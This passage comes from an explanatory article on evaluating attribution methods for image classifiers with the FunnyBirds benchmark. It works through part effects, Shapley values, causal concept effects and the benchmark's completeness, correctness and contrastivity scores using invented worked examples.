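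Opłatek and colleagues repeated the training with their own ProtoPNets, a type of prototype network, because neither the training code nor the original model was available to them. They followed the published procedure with several valid classes per image and reached an average accuracy of 93%, against 94% for the original. Versions built on two other backbones, VGG19 and DenseNet169, reached 96% and 97%.

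A network that classifies complete birds accurately may still handle incomplete ones badly, so incomplete birds need a separate check. For networks trained with the average cross-entropy, a researcher can subtract the lowest possible loss, ln |*V*|, from the loss on each image. The remainder is close to zero if the network divides its confidence evenly among the valid species. Calculating it separately for birds that lack one part, two parts and so on keeps good results on mild removals from hiding poor ones on severe removals.

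Accuracy alone can miss a failure on birds without any parts. Even an ideal network classifies only 2% of them correctly, and a network that gave the same species a probability of 98% for every bare body would have the same accuracy. If it spread the remaining 2% evenly over the other species, its average loss would be about 7.65, far above the ideal 3.91. This network would have learned to treat a bare body as a sign of one species, and its response to severe removals would partly reflect that association.

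Finally, the researcher should train the network again with a different random seed and repeat the measurements. Hesse and colleagues trained each model twice and used the run with the higher test accuracy, but for part effects it is more useful to report both runs. If the effects agree, they probably don't depend much on the random seed. If they disagree, both sets of measurements may still be right, because the species are so redundant that two networks can solve the task equally well with different parts. But if the networks also have a high loss on incomplete birds, they more likely disagree because they never learned to handle them.

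## Measuring how much each part matters

The importance of a part is the difference between two outputs of the classifier. The part effect of part *p* in image *x* is

$$\Delta_p(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}),$$

where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the same scene rendered without the part and *f* is the target logit, the score for the bird's true species. A positive effect means that the part raised this score, and a negative effect means that the part lowered it.

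In an invented example, the target logit for a complete bird is 12.0. The logit is 8.0 without the beak, 9.0 without the wings, 9.5 without the tail, 11.0 without the feet and 11.8 without the eyes. The part effects are therefore 4.0, 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Measuring them takes six renderings, one of the complete bird and one for each missing part.

Many explanation methods remove features from the input and measure how the model's output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 of these methods, including LIME, differ only in how they remove a feature, which output they track and how they summarise the results. The paper traces the idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for the cause of an event by comparing two cases that are alike in all respects but one.

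Covert and colleagues require that, after a feature is removed, the model's output no longer depend on what that feature was. Blurring a part fails this requirement, as does covering it with a black patch of the same shape. Re-rendering the scene without the part meets it, because two birds that differ only in their beaks produce identical images once the beaks are removed.

### Choosing which output to track

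The classifier's answer depends on how the target logit compares with the logits of the other species, and removing a part can change those too. The table extends the invented bird example with a runner-up, the species with the second-highest logit. The margin is the target logit minus the runner-up's logit. The other 48 species have a logit of 0 throughout.

| Part removed | Target logit | Runner-up's logit | Fall in target logit | Fall in margin | Fall in probability |
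|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 5.0 | – | – | – |
| Beak | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 points |
| Wings | 9.0 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 37.9 points |
| Tail | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 points |
| Feet | 11.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | under 0.1 points |
| Eyes | 11.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | under 0.1 points |

Removing the beak lowers the target logit the most, but removing the wings has the largest effect on the margin and the probability. Without the wings, the correct species' logit falls by 3.0 and another species' logit rises by 3.5, which could happen if the two species differ only in their wings. Removing the feet lowers both logits equally, so the classifier comes no closer to changing its answer.

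Probabilities are a poor measure of reliance when the classifier is confident. The classifier gives the complete bird a probability of 99.9%, and removing the beak lowers the logit by a third but the probability by only 3 percentage points. Training on incomplete birds makes the problem worse. Covert and colleagues point out that a network trained with missing features approximates the probability of each class given the features that remain. After most single removals, only one FunnyBirds species still fits, so an ideal network would show almost no change in probability for any part, whichever parts it used.

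Logits have a different weakness, because the training loss depends only on the differences between them. If a network added 3 points to all 50 logits whenever it detected a beak, its probabilities would stay the same, but its beak effect would be 3 points larger. The margin avoids this problem because the extra points cancel out. So do the log-odds, which Covert and colleagues list as another common choice. They are the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the combined probability of all other classes, so they take every other class into account.

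The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. The margin is better for measuring how close a classifier came to another answer. To check an explanation, researchers should measure the output it describes, which for classifier attribution methods is usually the target logit. Hesse and colleagues compared attribution maps with drops in the logit in their 2024 tests on photographs. For a VGG16, almost every method scored lower when they computed its maps from the probabilities instead of the logits. The probability maps were not necessarily worse explanations, since the test measured them against a different quantity.

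The size of a logit effect also can't be compared directly between networks. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles every part's effect and makes the network more confident, but it doesn't change the order of the parts or the predicted species. In the same paper, Hesse and colleagues therefore favour comparing networks with scores based on the order of the effects, which a change in confidence alone cannot improve.

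For a misclassified bird, the part effect measures evidence for the correct species, not the one the network chose. Tracking the chosen species' logit instead would help explain the mistake. Few images are affected, because the networks are at least 94% accurate on FunnyBirds.

### The 5% rule

Some tests of explanations depend on whether a part matters at all, not only on how much it matters. Hesse and colleagues count a part as unimportant if removing it lowers the target logit by less than 5%. For the invented bird, this threshold is 0.6, so the eyes are unimportant and the other four parts are important. A threshold is necessary because almost any change to the pixels will move the logit a little.

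The rule counts only drops in the logit. If removing the tail raised the logit from 12.0 to 15.0, the tail would count as unimportant, even though the classifier reacts to it. An explanation could then lose points for correctly marking the tail as evidence against the species.

A more basic problem is that logits have no natural zero, so a percentage of a logit has no fixed meaning. Adding 10 to every logit for every image changes no prediction, probability or part effect, but it raises the complete bird's logit to 22.0 and the threshold to 1.1. The feet, whose effect is 1.0, then no longer count as important. Subtracting 10 from the original logits instead lowers the threshold to 0.1, which makes the eyes count as important.

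Real networks probably don't drift this far. With ordinary cross-entropy, each training step raises some logits and lowers others by amounts that cancel out, so the average over all classes tends to stay near its starting value, usually close to zero. The B-cos network uses a binary cross-entropy loss instead, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and adding a constant would change the probabilities. The same 5% can therefore be a stricter test for one network than for another.

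Setting the threshold at 5% of the difference between the complete bird's target logit and the bare body's would avoid the problem. Suppose the invented bird has a target logit of 0 once all five parts are gone. Removing the parts then lowers the logit by 12.0, and 5% of that is again 0.6. Adding 10 to all logits raises the complete bird's to 22.0 and the bare body's to 10.0, but the difference and the threshold stay the same. This method needs only one more rendering per bird.

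### Sensitivity to the background

Hesse and colleagues apply the same rule to the objects behind the bird. They remove these objects one at a time, and their background independence score is the share of objects whose removal lowers the target logit by less than 5%:

$$\text{BI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,o)} \left[\, f(x) - f(x_{\setminus o}) < |0.05\, f(x)| \,\right].$$

The sum runs over all *M* pairs of an image *x* and a background object *o* in it, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score guards against a trivial way of doing well, where a network reacts to everything in the image and an explanation that marks the whole image is therefore correct but useless.

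VGG16 scored 0.99, the B-cos network 0.87 and the other five networks 1.00 after rounding. These scores are reassuring, but a network can score 1.00 even when the background affects its output. If removing any one of four trees lowered the invented bird's logit by 0.5, all four would pass, although removing them together might lower it by 2.0, twice the effect of removing the feet. Rendering each bird once without any background objects would reveal this combined effect. An object that lowers the target logit also passes, because removing it raises the logit.

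Hesse and colleagues call the B-cos network's lower score surprising. The network may use the background more, but the threshold may also be stricter for it if its target logits are smaller. Comparing the effects of background objects and bird parts in the same network would help decide between these explanations, because this comparison doesn't use a threshold set as a percentage of a logit.

### When parts depend on each other

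Removing parts one at a time can badly mislead us about how a classifier uses them together. For example, a classifier might output 10 when two parts are present and 0 when both are missing. Either part alone may be enough for the full output, or the classifier may need both.

| | Either part suffices | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with one part | 10 | 0 |
| Effect of removing one part | 0 | 10 |
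| Effect of removing both parts | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of each part | 5 | 5 |

When either part is enough for the classifier, removing just one has an effect of 0, even though the whole output depends on the pair. When the classifier needs both, removing either one has an effect of 10, so the two effects add up to twice the output. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that are important as a group. This problem can arise in FunnyBirds because several combinations of parts are usually enough to identify a species.

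The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to share what players in a cooperative game earn together, divides the output differently. For a bird, the calculation starts from the bare body, adds the parts one by one and records how much each addition raises the logit. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. If either of two parts is enough to raise the logit by 10, the first one added contributes 10 and the other 0, so each averages 5. If both are needed, the first contributes 0 and the second 10, so each again averages 5.

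In general, for a set *D* of *d* parts,

$$\phi_p = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{p\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(u(S \cup \{p\}) - u(S)\big),$$

where *S* is a set of parts that doesn't include *p*, |*S*| is the number of parts in it and *u*(*S*) is the target logit of a bird that has only those parts. The formula gives equal weight to each possible number of other parts. For the beak of a five-part bird, one fifth of the value comes from adding the beak to a bare body, one fifth from adding it to birds with one other part, and so on up to birds with all four. The part effect uses only birds with all four.

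Shapley values always add up to the difference in logit between the complete bird and the bare body. If the invented bird's bare body has a logit of 0, its Shapley values must total 12.0, whereas the five part effects total 10.7. The 1.3-point gap shows that the parts interact. Parts can also interact without producing a gap, because overlap between some parts can offset dependence between others. The related Banzhaf value weights every set of other parts equally, but Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the full difference.

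The number of renderings needed to compute Shapley values doubles with each additional part. Five parts have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so each bird needs 32 renderings instead of six, or 16,000 instead of 3,000 for the 500 test images. This is feasible, and the training images already include birds with any number of parts missing. An image cut into 16 patches would need 65,536 versions, so researchers who work with patches or pixels usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of combinations.

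Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of the summaries they examine. It accounts for interactions between parts but doesn't show what kind they are. Each part gets 5 whether the classifier needs only one of the two parts or both. Removing the parts singly and then together distinguishes these cases. A five-part bird has ten pairs of parts, so 16 renderings cover the complete bird, each part removed alone and each pair removed together.

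Whether two parts interact also depends on which output is measured. Suppose the target class has a logit of 12, the only other class has a logit of 5, and each of two parts adds 4 points to the target logit. Removing either part lowers the target logit by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8, so the parts do not interact in the logit. But the target's probability falls from 99.9% to 95% after one removal and to 27% after both. Measured by probability, the parts seem to compensate for each other, because removing one has little effect while the other remains. Researchers who claim that two parts compensate for each other should therefore state which output they measured.

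### From single images to an average effect

A part effect belongs to one bird in one scene. To learn whether a classifier relies on beaks in general, a researcher can average the beak effect over many images. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define such an average for any concept that people can name, such as a car or the colour green:

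$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=0)].$$

Here *I* is an image, *C* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, *g* is the process that produces the images, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over them. The *do* means setting the concept to the given value and leaving everything else as it was. Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment. If *C* is the presence of a beak, *g* renders otherwise complete FunnyBirds, and *f* is the target logit, the formula gives the average part effect of the beak.

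Without the *do*, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, and other differences between the two groups could confound the comparison. Goyal and colleagues give the example of photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. If a classifier recognises bicycles without using cars, editing the cars out would leave its bicycle score almost unchanged. The score would still be higher on average for photographs with cars, because more of them contain bicycles.

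They tested this on simple images of a single bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Changing only the colour had no effect on the trained classifier, but simply comparing red images with green ones gave an effect of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect classifier that ignores colour would be expected to give about the same result, because horizontal bars make up 60% of the red images and 40% of the green ones. TCAV, an explanation method that looks for a concept in a network's internal activity, gave colour a score of 0.76.

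The classifier did start to use colour when 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red. The true effect was 0.58, but the plain comparison and TCAV both gave 1.00. The plain comparison also overstated the effect when Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The object's true effect was 0.69 when it appeared in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, while the plain comparison gave 0.84. They chose two rooms that are easy to confuse because classifiers tended not to use the object when the rooms were easy to tell apart. The effect of a concept therefore depends on both how often it accompanies the class and how much the classifier needs it.

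The FunnyBirds training images could mislead in the same way. If the number of missing parts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, the altered birds without a beak also lack 2.7 of their other four parts on average, while those with a beak lack only 1.3. Comparing the two groups would therefore mix the effect of a missing beak with the effects of other missing parts, such as tails and wings. Rendering the same bird with and without its beak avoids this.

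Goyal and colleagues assume that they can change one concept without changing any others, and they note that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. It is also hard to do in photographs, so they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images, to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. One version of this method came close to the true effects on the bars, but another estimated 0.04 where the true effect was 0.39. For photographs of faces, they had no true effects and used results from another image generator as a reference. Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence than agreement with a known effect, since both may change more than the concept.

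They also propose two checks that can also be used on rendered birds. First, a change that must matter should have a large effect, which a researcher could test by removing all five parts. Second, a change that can't matter should have no effect. A researcher could test this by rendering the same scene twice without changing it, which would expose any randomness in the rendering.

A part's average effect can be zero even if the classifier uses the part in every image. For example, the beak might raise the target logit by 3 in half of the images and lower it by 3 in the other half. The average also combines four versions of the beak, one of which may be far more useful than the others. Reporting the spread of the effects, or a separate average for each version, would show such differences.

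The result also depends on which birds go into the average. If the birds are otherwise complete, the beak's average effect is the average effect of removing only the beak. If the birds instead have from zero to four other parts, with each number equally likely and the parts chosen at random, the beak's average effect is its average Shapley value. A researcher who chooses between part effects and Shapley values is therefore also choosing the kind of bird on which to measure the beak's importance.

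### What "ground truth" means here

Hesse and colleagues call the measured effects of parts "ground-truth" importance scores, keeping the term in quotation marks. They argue that interventions can reveal the causal structure that an explanation should approximate. The complete structure is the model itself, so the standard for judging explanations must simplify it, as explanations do. Their standard assumes a hypothetical simpler model that processes each part separately, though they acknowledge that the real model may not work this way.

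Using interventions is justified because the measured effects don't depend on any explanation method. An attribution map with one total per part is also as simple as a list of five effects, which answers the complaint that five numbers can't capture a network with millions of weights.

Single removals are not necessarily the right simplification. Shapley values come from the same kind of intervention and also give one number per part, but they can rank the parts differently. Suppose a bird's logit rises by 8 points if its beak, its tail or both are present, and by another 2 points if its wings are present. The part effects are 0 for the beak, 0 for the tail and 2 for the wings, while the Shapley values are 4, 4 and 2. An explanation that ranks the wings last therefore agrees with the Shapley values but not with the part effects, although both measures describe the network correctly.

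Hesse and colleagues give two more reasons for their choice. The first is that earlier single-deletion tests make the same assumption, but this shows only that the assumption is common. The second is that most explanations give the importance of each feature individually, which makes it too early, in their view, to test explanations of several parts at once. This doesn't favour part effects over Shapley values, which are also given for each part but take the other parts into account. In their 2024 paper, they accept that there is no single correct answer to how simple the approximation should be.

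The choice of measure matters because explanation methods also differ in which one they use. Covert and colleagues prove that, if nothing else constrains the fit, LIME's linear model can reproduce single-removal effects, Banzhaf values or Shapley values, depending only on how it weights the altered images. A version designed to produce Shapley values could compute them exactly and still disagree with the part effects.

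With only five parts, a researcher can compute both the Shapley values and the part effects from the same 32 renderings and compare each explanation with both. If an explanation disagrees with both, the choice of standard is unlikely to be the reason. If it agrees only with the Shapley values, it may describe the network well but measure something other than the part effects.

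## Scoring an explanation against the measured effects

An attribution map for a 256 × 256 FunnyBirds image has 65,536 scores, one per pixel, but removing the parts one at a time gives only five effects. To compare the two, a researcher has to reduce the map to the same five parts. Hesse and colleagues therefore pass every explanation through two interface functions. *PI* (part importance) returns a number for each part, and *P* returns the set of parts that count as important. Six tests use these outputs, and most compare them with the classifier's responses to removed parts.

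### Converting an explanation into part scores

For an attribution map, PI is the sum of the pixel scores inside a part's mask. Hesse and colleagues first widen the mask with a 5 × 5 kernel, which adds a two-pixel border so the sum includes the part's edges. This enlarges small parts proportionally more than large ones. An eye region of 12 × 12 pixels grows to 16 × 16, an increase of 78%, while a wing of 60 × 50 pixels grows by only 15%. The widened masks of neighbouring parts, such as the eyes and the beak, can also overlap, and the shared pixels count towards both parts.

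The invented bird has part effects of 4.0 for the beak, 3.0 for the wings, 2.5 for the tail, 1.0 for the feet and 0.2 for the eyes. Suppose an attribution map of this bird has a total score of 100, and its scores sum to 30 on the wings, 20 on the tail, 12 on the beak, 8 on the eyes and 5 on the feet, with the other 25 on the body and background. The five part sums are the values of PI. A part belongs to P if its sum is at least *t*% of the total, so a threshold of 10% puts the wings, tail and beak in P.

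This rule works poorly if the map has negative scores, which some methods give to pixels that are evidence against the class. When positive and negative scores nearly cancel, *t*% of the total is close to zero, so parts with tiny sums count as important.

| Type of explanation | Example | PI | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Integrated Gradients | Sum of pixel scores in the widened mask | Parts with at least *t*% of the total score |
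| Attention map | Rollout | The same sum | The same rule |
| Binary map | LIME | Not defined | Parts with at least *t*% of their pixels marked |
| Prototypes | ProtoPNet | Sum of the scores of the prototypes' boxes within the part | Parts with at least *t*% of their pixels inside a box |

Rollout estimates how much each image patch contributes to a vision transformer's output by combining the model's attention weights across layers. It produces a map, as other explanation methods do, but the map is the same for every class.

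Hesse and colleagues use LIME as a binary map, which only separates important pixels from unimportant ones, so they leave its PI undefined. They could have defined it, because LIME's linear model gives each image region a weight. Spreading each weight over its region's pixels and then summing the pixel values within each part would give one number for each of the five parts.

For a prototype network, the explanation is a set of bounding boxes, one around each region that resembles a prototype of the class. Every pixel in a box receives the same score, the similarity multiplied by the weight that connects the prototype to the class. A large box therefore assigns importance to parts unrelated to the match. Opłatek and colleagues show a box that covers almost the whole bird and gives the eyes an importance of 333.04, when the correct value was 0. They suggest summing the similarity maps that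 the boxes come from, because these maps show how strongly each location matches. P can then be computed as it is for attribution maps. In one of their examples, the beak scores 488, the feet 371 and the eyes 74, which is below the threshold.

The meaning of the threshold *t* differs between rows of the table. A threshold of 2% means 2% of the map's total score for an attribution map, but 2% of the part's own area for a binary map. With a binary map, the tail therefore counts as important even if the marked region barely overlaps it.

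### Finding enough parts, but not too many

An explanation is complete if it covers everything the decision depends on. Three of the tests use P to measure completeness, and a fourth uses it to penalise explanations that include too much.

The controlled synthetic data check (CSDC) measures whether P contains enough parts to identify the species. The designers know every species' parts, so they can list the smallest sets that single out the bird in image *n*. If $S_{n,i}$ are these sets and $P_n$ is the explanation's set,

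$$\text{CSDC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_i \frac{|P_n \cap S_{n,i}|}{|S_{n,i}|}.$$

Suppose the invented bird can be identified from its beak and wings alone, or from its tail, feet and eyes alone. If P consists of the wings, tail and beak, it contains all of the first set and scores 1. If P consists of only the wings and tail, it contains half of the first set and a third of the second, and scores 0.5.

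Hesse and colleagues argue that a classifier with near-perfect accuracy must use at least one sufficient set, and they exclude misclassified images, where this may not hold. The argument doesn't identify which set the classifier uses, so an explanation that lists the tail, feet and eyes gets a full score even if the classifier relies entirely on the beak and wings. The check is also fairly easy to pass. If the 50 species are a random draw, the tail, wings and beak together uniquely identify about 81% of them, so an explanation that lists these three parts for every bird would score well without any knowledge of the classifier.

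The preservation check (PC) and the deletion check (DC) do involve the classifier. For PC, the renderer keeps only the parts in P, and the explanation passes if the predicted class stays the same. For DC, it removes the parts in P, and the explanation passes if the prediction changes:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} [\hat f(x_n^{\text{keep}}) = \hat f(x_n)], \qquad \text{DC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} [\hat f(x_n^{\text{del}}) \neq \hat f(x_n)].$$

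Here $\hat f$ is the predicted class, and a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 10%, PC removes the invented bird's feet and eyes, and DC removes its wings, tail and beak.

An explanation can fail DC by chance, even if it lists the right parts. Feet and eyes alone fit about four other species on average, so an ideal network would have to guess, and in roughly a quarter of such cases it would guess the original species.

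Distractibility (D) measures how well the explanation avoids things that don't matter. Despite the name, a higher score is better. Hesse and colleagues remove each bird part and each background object in turn and collect those that are unimportant under the 5% rule in a set $U_n$. Then

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|P_n \cap U_n|}{|U_n|}.$$

Suppose four trees stand behind the invented bird. None of them affects the classifier's output, and the map gives each tree 1 of its 100 points. The unimportant set consists of the eyes and the four trees. The table shows how the threshold affects two of the scores.

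| Threshold *t* | Important parts | CSDC | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All five | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6% | Wings, tail, beak, eyes | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10% | Wings, tail, beak | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15% | Wings, tail | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 40% | None | 0.0 | 1.0 |

At 6%, the eyes count as important although removing them barely changes the logit, and distractibility falls from 1.0 to 0.8. At 15%, the set no longer includes the beak, the part with the largest effect, and CSDC falls by half.

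The tests can also conflict when parts can substitute for each other. One example is the bird whose logit rises by 8 points with its beak, its tail or both, and by another 2 with its wings. The beak and the tail both count as unimportant for distractibility, because removing either one alone leaves the logit unchanged. An explanation that lists only the wings therefore scores 1 on distractibility, but a bird reduced to its wings has lost 8 of the 10 points and may well fail the preservation check. Adding the beak to the list restores the full logit but lowers the distractibility score. On such birds, even an explanation based on perfect knowledge of the classifier may not score 1 on both tests.

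Papers also define an unimportant part in slightly different ways. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), who use the FunnyBirds tests for a new attribution method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe a part as unimportant if removing it *changes* the logit by less than 5%, whereas Hesse and colleagues refer only to drops. Authors should therefore specify which rule their code applies.

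### Ranking the parts

Single deletion (SD) is the only test of correctness, and it uses the whole order of the parts instead of dividing them into important and unimportant ones. For each image, it compares the five PI values with the five part effects:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho(\text{PI}_n, \Delta_n).$$

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, which replaces each list of numbers with its ranks and measures how well the ranks agree. It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The formula rescales it so that scores run from 0 to 1. An explanation that ranks the parts at random scores 0.5 on average.

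| Part | Part effect | Rank | PI | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4.0 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Wings | 3.0 | 2 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail | 2.5 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Feet | 1.0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Eyes | 0.2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences *d*² add up to 8. For *k* parts without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{k(k^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6,$$

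so this image contributes 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 to the average.

Ranks make sense here because attribution scores and logits have different units, but they leave out the size of the effects. Swapping two neighbouring parts in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.05, whether their effects differ by 3 points or by 0.01. Hesse and colleagues later used the same kind of correlation for patches of photographs.

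### Explaining a different class

Target sensitivity (TS) tests whether an explanation changes in the right way when the class being explained changes. Hesse and colleagues call this property contrastivity. For each image, they choose two other species, A and B, that each share exactly two parts with the bird, with no overlap between the pairs. Suppose the bird shares its beak and tail with A, and its wings and feet with B. The explanation for A should then give more importance to the beak and tail, and less to the wings and feet, than the explanation for B does.

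Let $a_n(A)$ be the summed PI of the two parts shared with A in the explanation for A, and $a_n(B)$ the sum for the same two parts in the explanation for B. Let $b_n$ do the same for the parts shared with B. The score is

$$\text{TS} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big( [a_n(A) > a_n(B)] + [b_n(B) > b_n(A)] \big).$$

An image contributes 1 if both comparisons are correct, 0.5 if one is and 0 if neither is. Suitable species should be easy to find, since any given bird should share exactly two parts with about 12 of the other 49. Hesse and colleagues use only images for which removing the beak and tail lowers the classifier's logit for A more than removing the wings and feet does, and the reverse holds for B. Without this condition, a correct explanation of a classifier that ignores the shared parts would be penalized.

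The formula compares sums from two different maps, so it also depends on their overall strength. Suppose the map for A assigns 40 to the beak and tail and 30 to the wings and feet, while the map for B assigns them 15 and 25. Each map has its higher sum on the parts of its own species. But the map for A is stronger everywhere, so its sum for the wings and feet exceeds that of the map for B, and the image contributes only 0.5. Scaling both maps to the same total over the parts would raise the contribution to 1.

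### Combining the scores and choosing the threshold

Hesse and colleagues average the first three tests, then average the result with distractibility to obtain completeness:

$$\text{Com} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{CSDC} + \text{PC} + \text{DC}}{3} + D\right).$$

Correctness is the SD score and contrastivity is the TS score. The overall score is the mean of the three,

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{\text{Com} + \text{SD} + \text{TS}}{3}.$$

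Accuracy and background independence describe the classifier, so they are reported alongside this mean but not included in it. *ConEx* (2026), which proposes a method for making attribution maps easier to interpret, uses the same mean.

SD and TS each count for a third of the overall score, distractibility for a sixth, and CSDC, PC and DC for an eighteenth each. These weights follow from grouping the tests under three headings. A gain of 0.09 adds 0.03 to the overall score if it is in SD, but only 0.005 if it is in PC. There is no obvious reason why ranking the parts (SD) should matter six times as much as preserving the prediction (PC).

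The headings come from Co-12, a list of twelve properties that a good explanation may have. Hesse and colleagues leave out several of the twelve because researchers have paid them less attention or because a program can't judge them. A program can't judge compactness, for example, because people find an attribution map easier to read than a complicated formula, even though the map takes up more memory. Hesse and colleagues also leave out continuity, which is whether similar images receive similar explanations, though the tests could include it by re-rendering a bird from a slightly different viewpoint.

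Hesse and colleagues choose the *t* that best balances the three completeness tests against distractibility. Myana and colleagues describe a search from 1% to 50%. For the invented map, 10% would be the best threshold in the table above. Choosing *t* automatically is fairer than using a fixed value, because some methods concentrate their scores on a few pixels and others spread them widely. At a fixed 2%, which Hesse and colleagues use to illustrate the extracted parts, the invented map marks all five parts as important.

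The search for the threshold *t* makes the completeness score optimistic, because each explanation is scored at a threshold chosen using the test results. Only one number is chosen, using 500 images, so the gain from chance alone is probably small. A bigger problem is that people looking at a heatmap don't know the best threshold, so they may think the eyes are important when the test results indicate otherwise. Choosing *t* on training images would remove the first problem. Reporting the chosen value and the scores at nearby values would show how much the second one matters.

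### How the scores can mislead

A map that highlights the whole image scores well on every completeness measure except distractibility. It contains every sufficient set, so CSDC is 1. The preservation check removes nothing, so PC is also 1. The deletion check leaves a bare body, for which an ideal network guesses the original species 2% of the time, so DC is 0.98. Distractibility is 0, which brings the completeness score down to about 0.50. An explanation that lists no parts also scores about 0.50, because its distractibility is perfect. An explanation can therefore score about 0.50 without distinguishing important parts from unimportant ones.

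A silhouette of the bird is the same for every classifier, but it is harder to catch with these scores. It marks all five parts as important and none of the background objects. With the four trees of the invented example, its distractibility is 0.8 and its completeness about 0.90. With 20 unimportant objects in the background, wrongly listing the eyes lowers distractibility by only 1/21, and completeness rises to 0.97.

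In published results, a large gap between the three completeness tests and distractibility is a warning sign. ProtoPNet's original scores, for instance, were above 0.9 on all three completeness tests but 0.58 on distractibility. The silhouette shows no such gap, so researchers should calculate distractibility separately for bird parts and for background objects. The silhouette would score 0 for distractibility on the invented bird's parts, because it includes the only unimportant one. Publishing the silhouette's scores next to those of real methods would also show how much of a score comes from simply finding the bird.

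Part size affects the ranking because PI is a sum. A uniform map gives every pixel the same score, so it ranks the parts by area. Suppose the widened masks of the invented bird cover 3,000 pixels for the wings, 2,500 for the tail, 1,000 for the feet, 400 for the beak and 300 for the eyes. This order has a correlation of 0.4 with the part effects, which gives a score of 0.7, although the map contains no information about the classifier. A random order scores 0.5 on average, but the uniform map can be a harder baseline to beat if classifiers tend to rely on large parts.

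Taking the average score per pixel does not solve this, because it favours small parts. In the example map, the eyes have 8 points on 300 pixels, so averaging would move them up to second place, behind the beak, and lower the correlation from 0.6 to 0.4. The sum is the natural choice for methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose pixel scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and for a reference image, often a black one. Each part's sum is then its share of that difference. For methods without this property, neither the sum nor the average is clearly right.

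If a method were biased towards large parts, its PI values would rank the parts in nearly the same order for every bird, and P would often leave out the eyes and beak. Hesse and colleagues found that methods with coarse heatmaps tend to give incomplete explanations, and suggested that poor localization and the small size of the parts might be the causes. Researchers can check for the bias by reporting SD for both sums and averages, along with the score of a uniform map.

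Tests that don't apply to a method also distort its overall score. Because LIME has no PI, Hesse and colleagues enter 0 for both SD and TS. An SD score of 0 would normally mean that LIME had ranked the parts in exactly the wrong order on every image, but they never ran that test on LIME. On VGG16, LIME has a completeness of 0.91 but an overall score of 0.30.

Rollout also has a TS score of 0, which is easier to defend than LIME's. Its map is the same for every class, so it can't satisfy either comparison in the formula, and the formula itself would give 0. The score reflects a real limitation, since the map can't show why the network preferred one species to another. For LIME, a dash would be better than a zero. Averaging only the tests that apply would let a method improve its mean by avoiding the difficult ones, so it is better to compare methods test by test, on the tests they share.

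Myana and colleagues report their FunnyBirds scores separately, without an overall mean. Their table shows that the new method gains most on CSDC and distractibility, which depend on where the attribution lies. It has no such lead on PC, DC and SD. A single mean would have hidden this difference. Hesse and colleagues report an overall score, but doubt that one score is enough to compare methods properly.

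With only five parts, the SD score of a single image is very coarse. Without ties, the correlation can take only 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Of the 120 orders, 21 have a correlation of at least 0.6, so a random order does at least as well as the example map about one time in six. Averaging over 500 images removes most of this noise, so the mean score of random orders would usually lie between 0.48 and 0.52.

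Averaging doesn't help when the correct order is arbitrary. If a classifier uses only the tail, the other four effects are close to zero and their order means little. An explanation that ranks the tail first and the rest at random has identified everything that matters, yet it scores only 0.75 on average. To detect this, researchers can report how often the part ranked first by the explanation has the largest measured effect. In the worked example it doesn't, even though the explanation scores 0.8. Researchers can also report a Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order and is 0.55 for the same map.

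Small differences between methods also depend on the training run. When Hesse and colleagues trained three architectures a second time and evaluated two explanation methods on each, SD changed by up to 0.031 and the overall score by up to 0.039. PC and DC changed by up to 0.12 and 0.126, both for the vision transformer. On the released ResNet-50, Myana and colleagues report SD scores of 0.608 for their method and 0.615 for a competing one. Repeatedly resampling the test images and recalculating this difference would show whether it is reliable for that network. To find out whether it holds for ResNet-50 in general, researchers would have to train several ResNet-50 networks and compare the two methods on each.

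## What the tests found, and which scores misled

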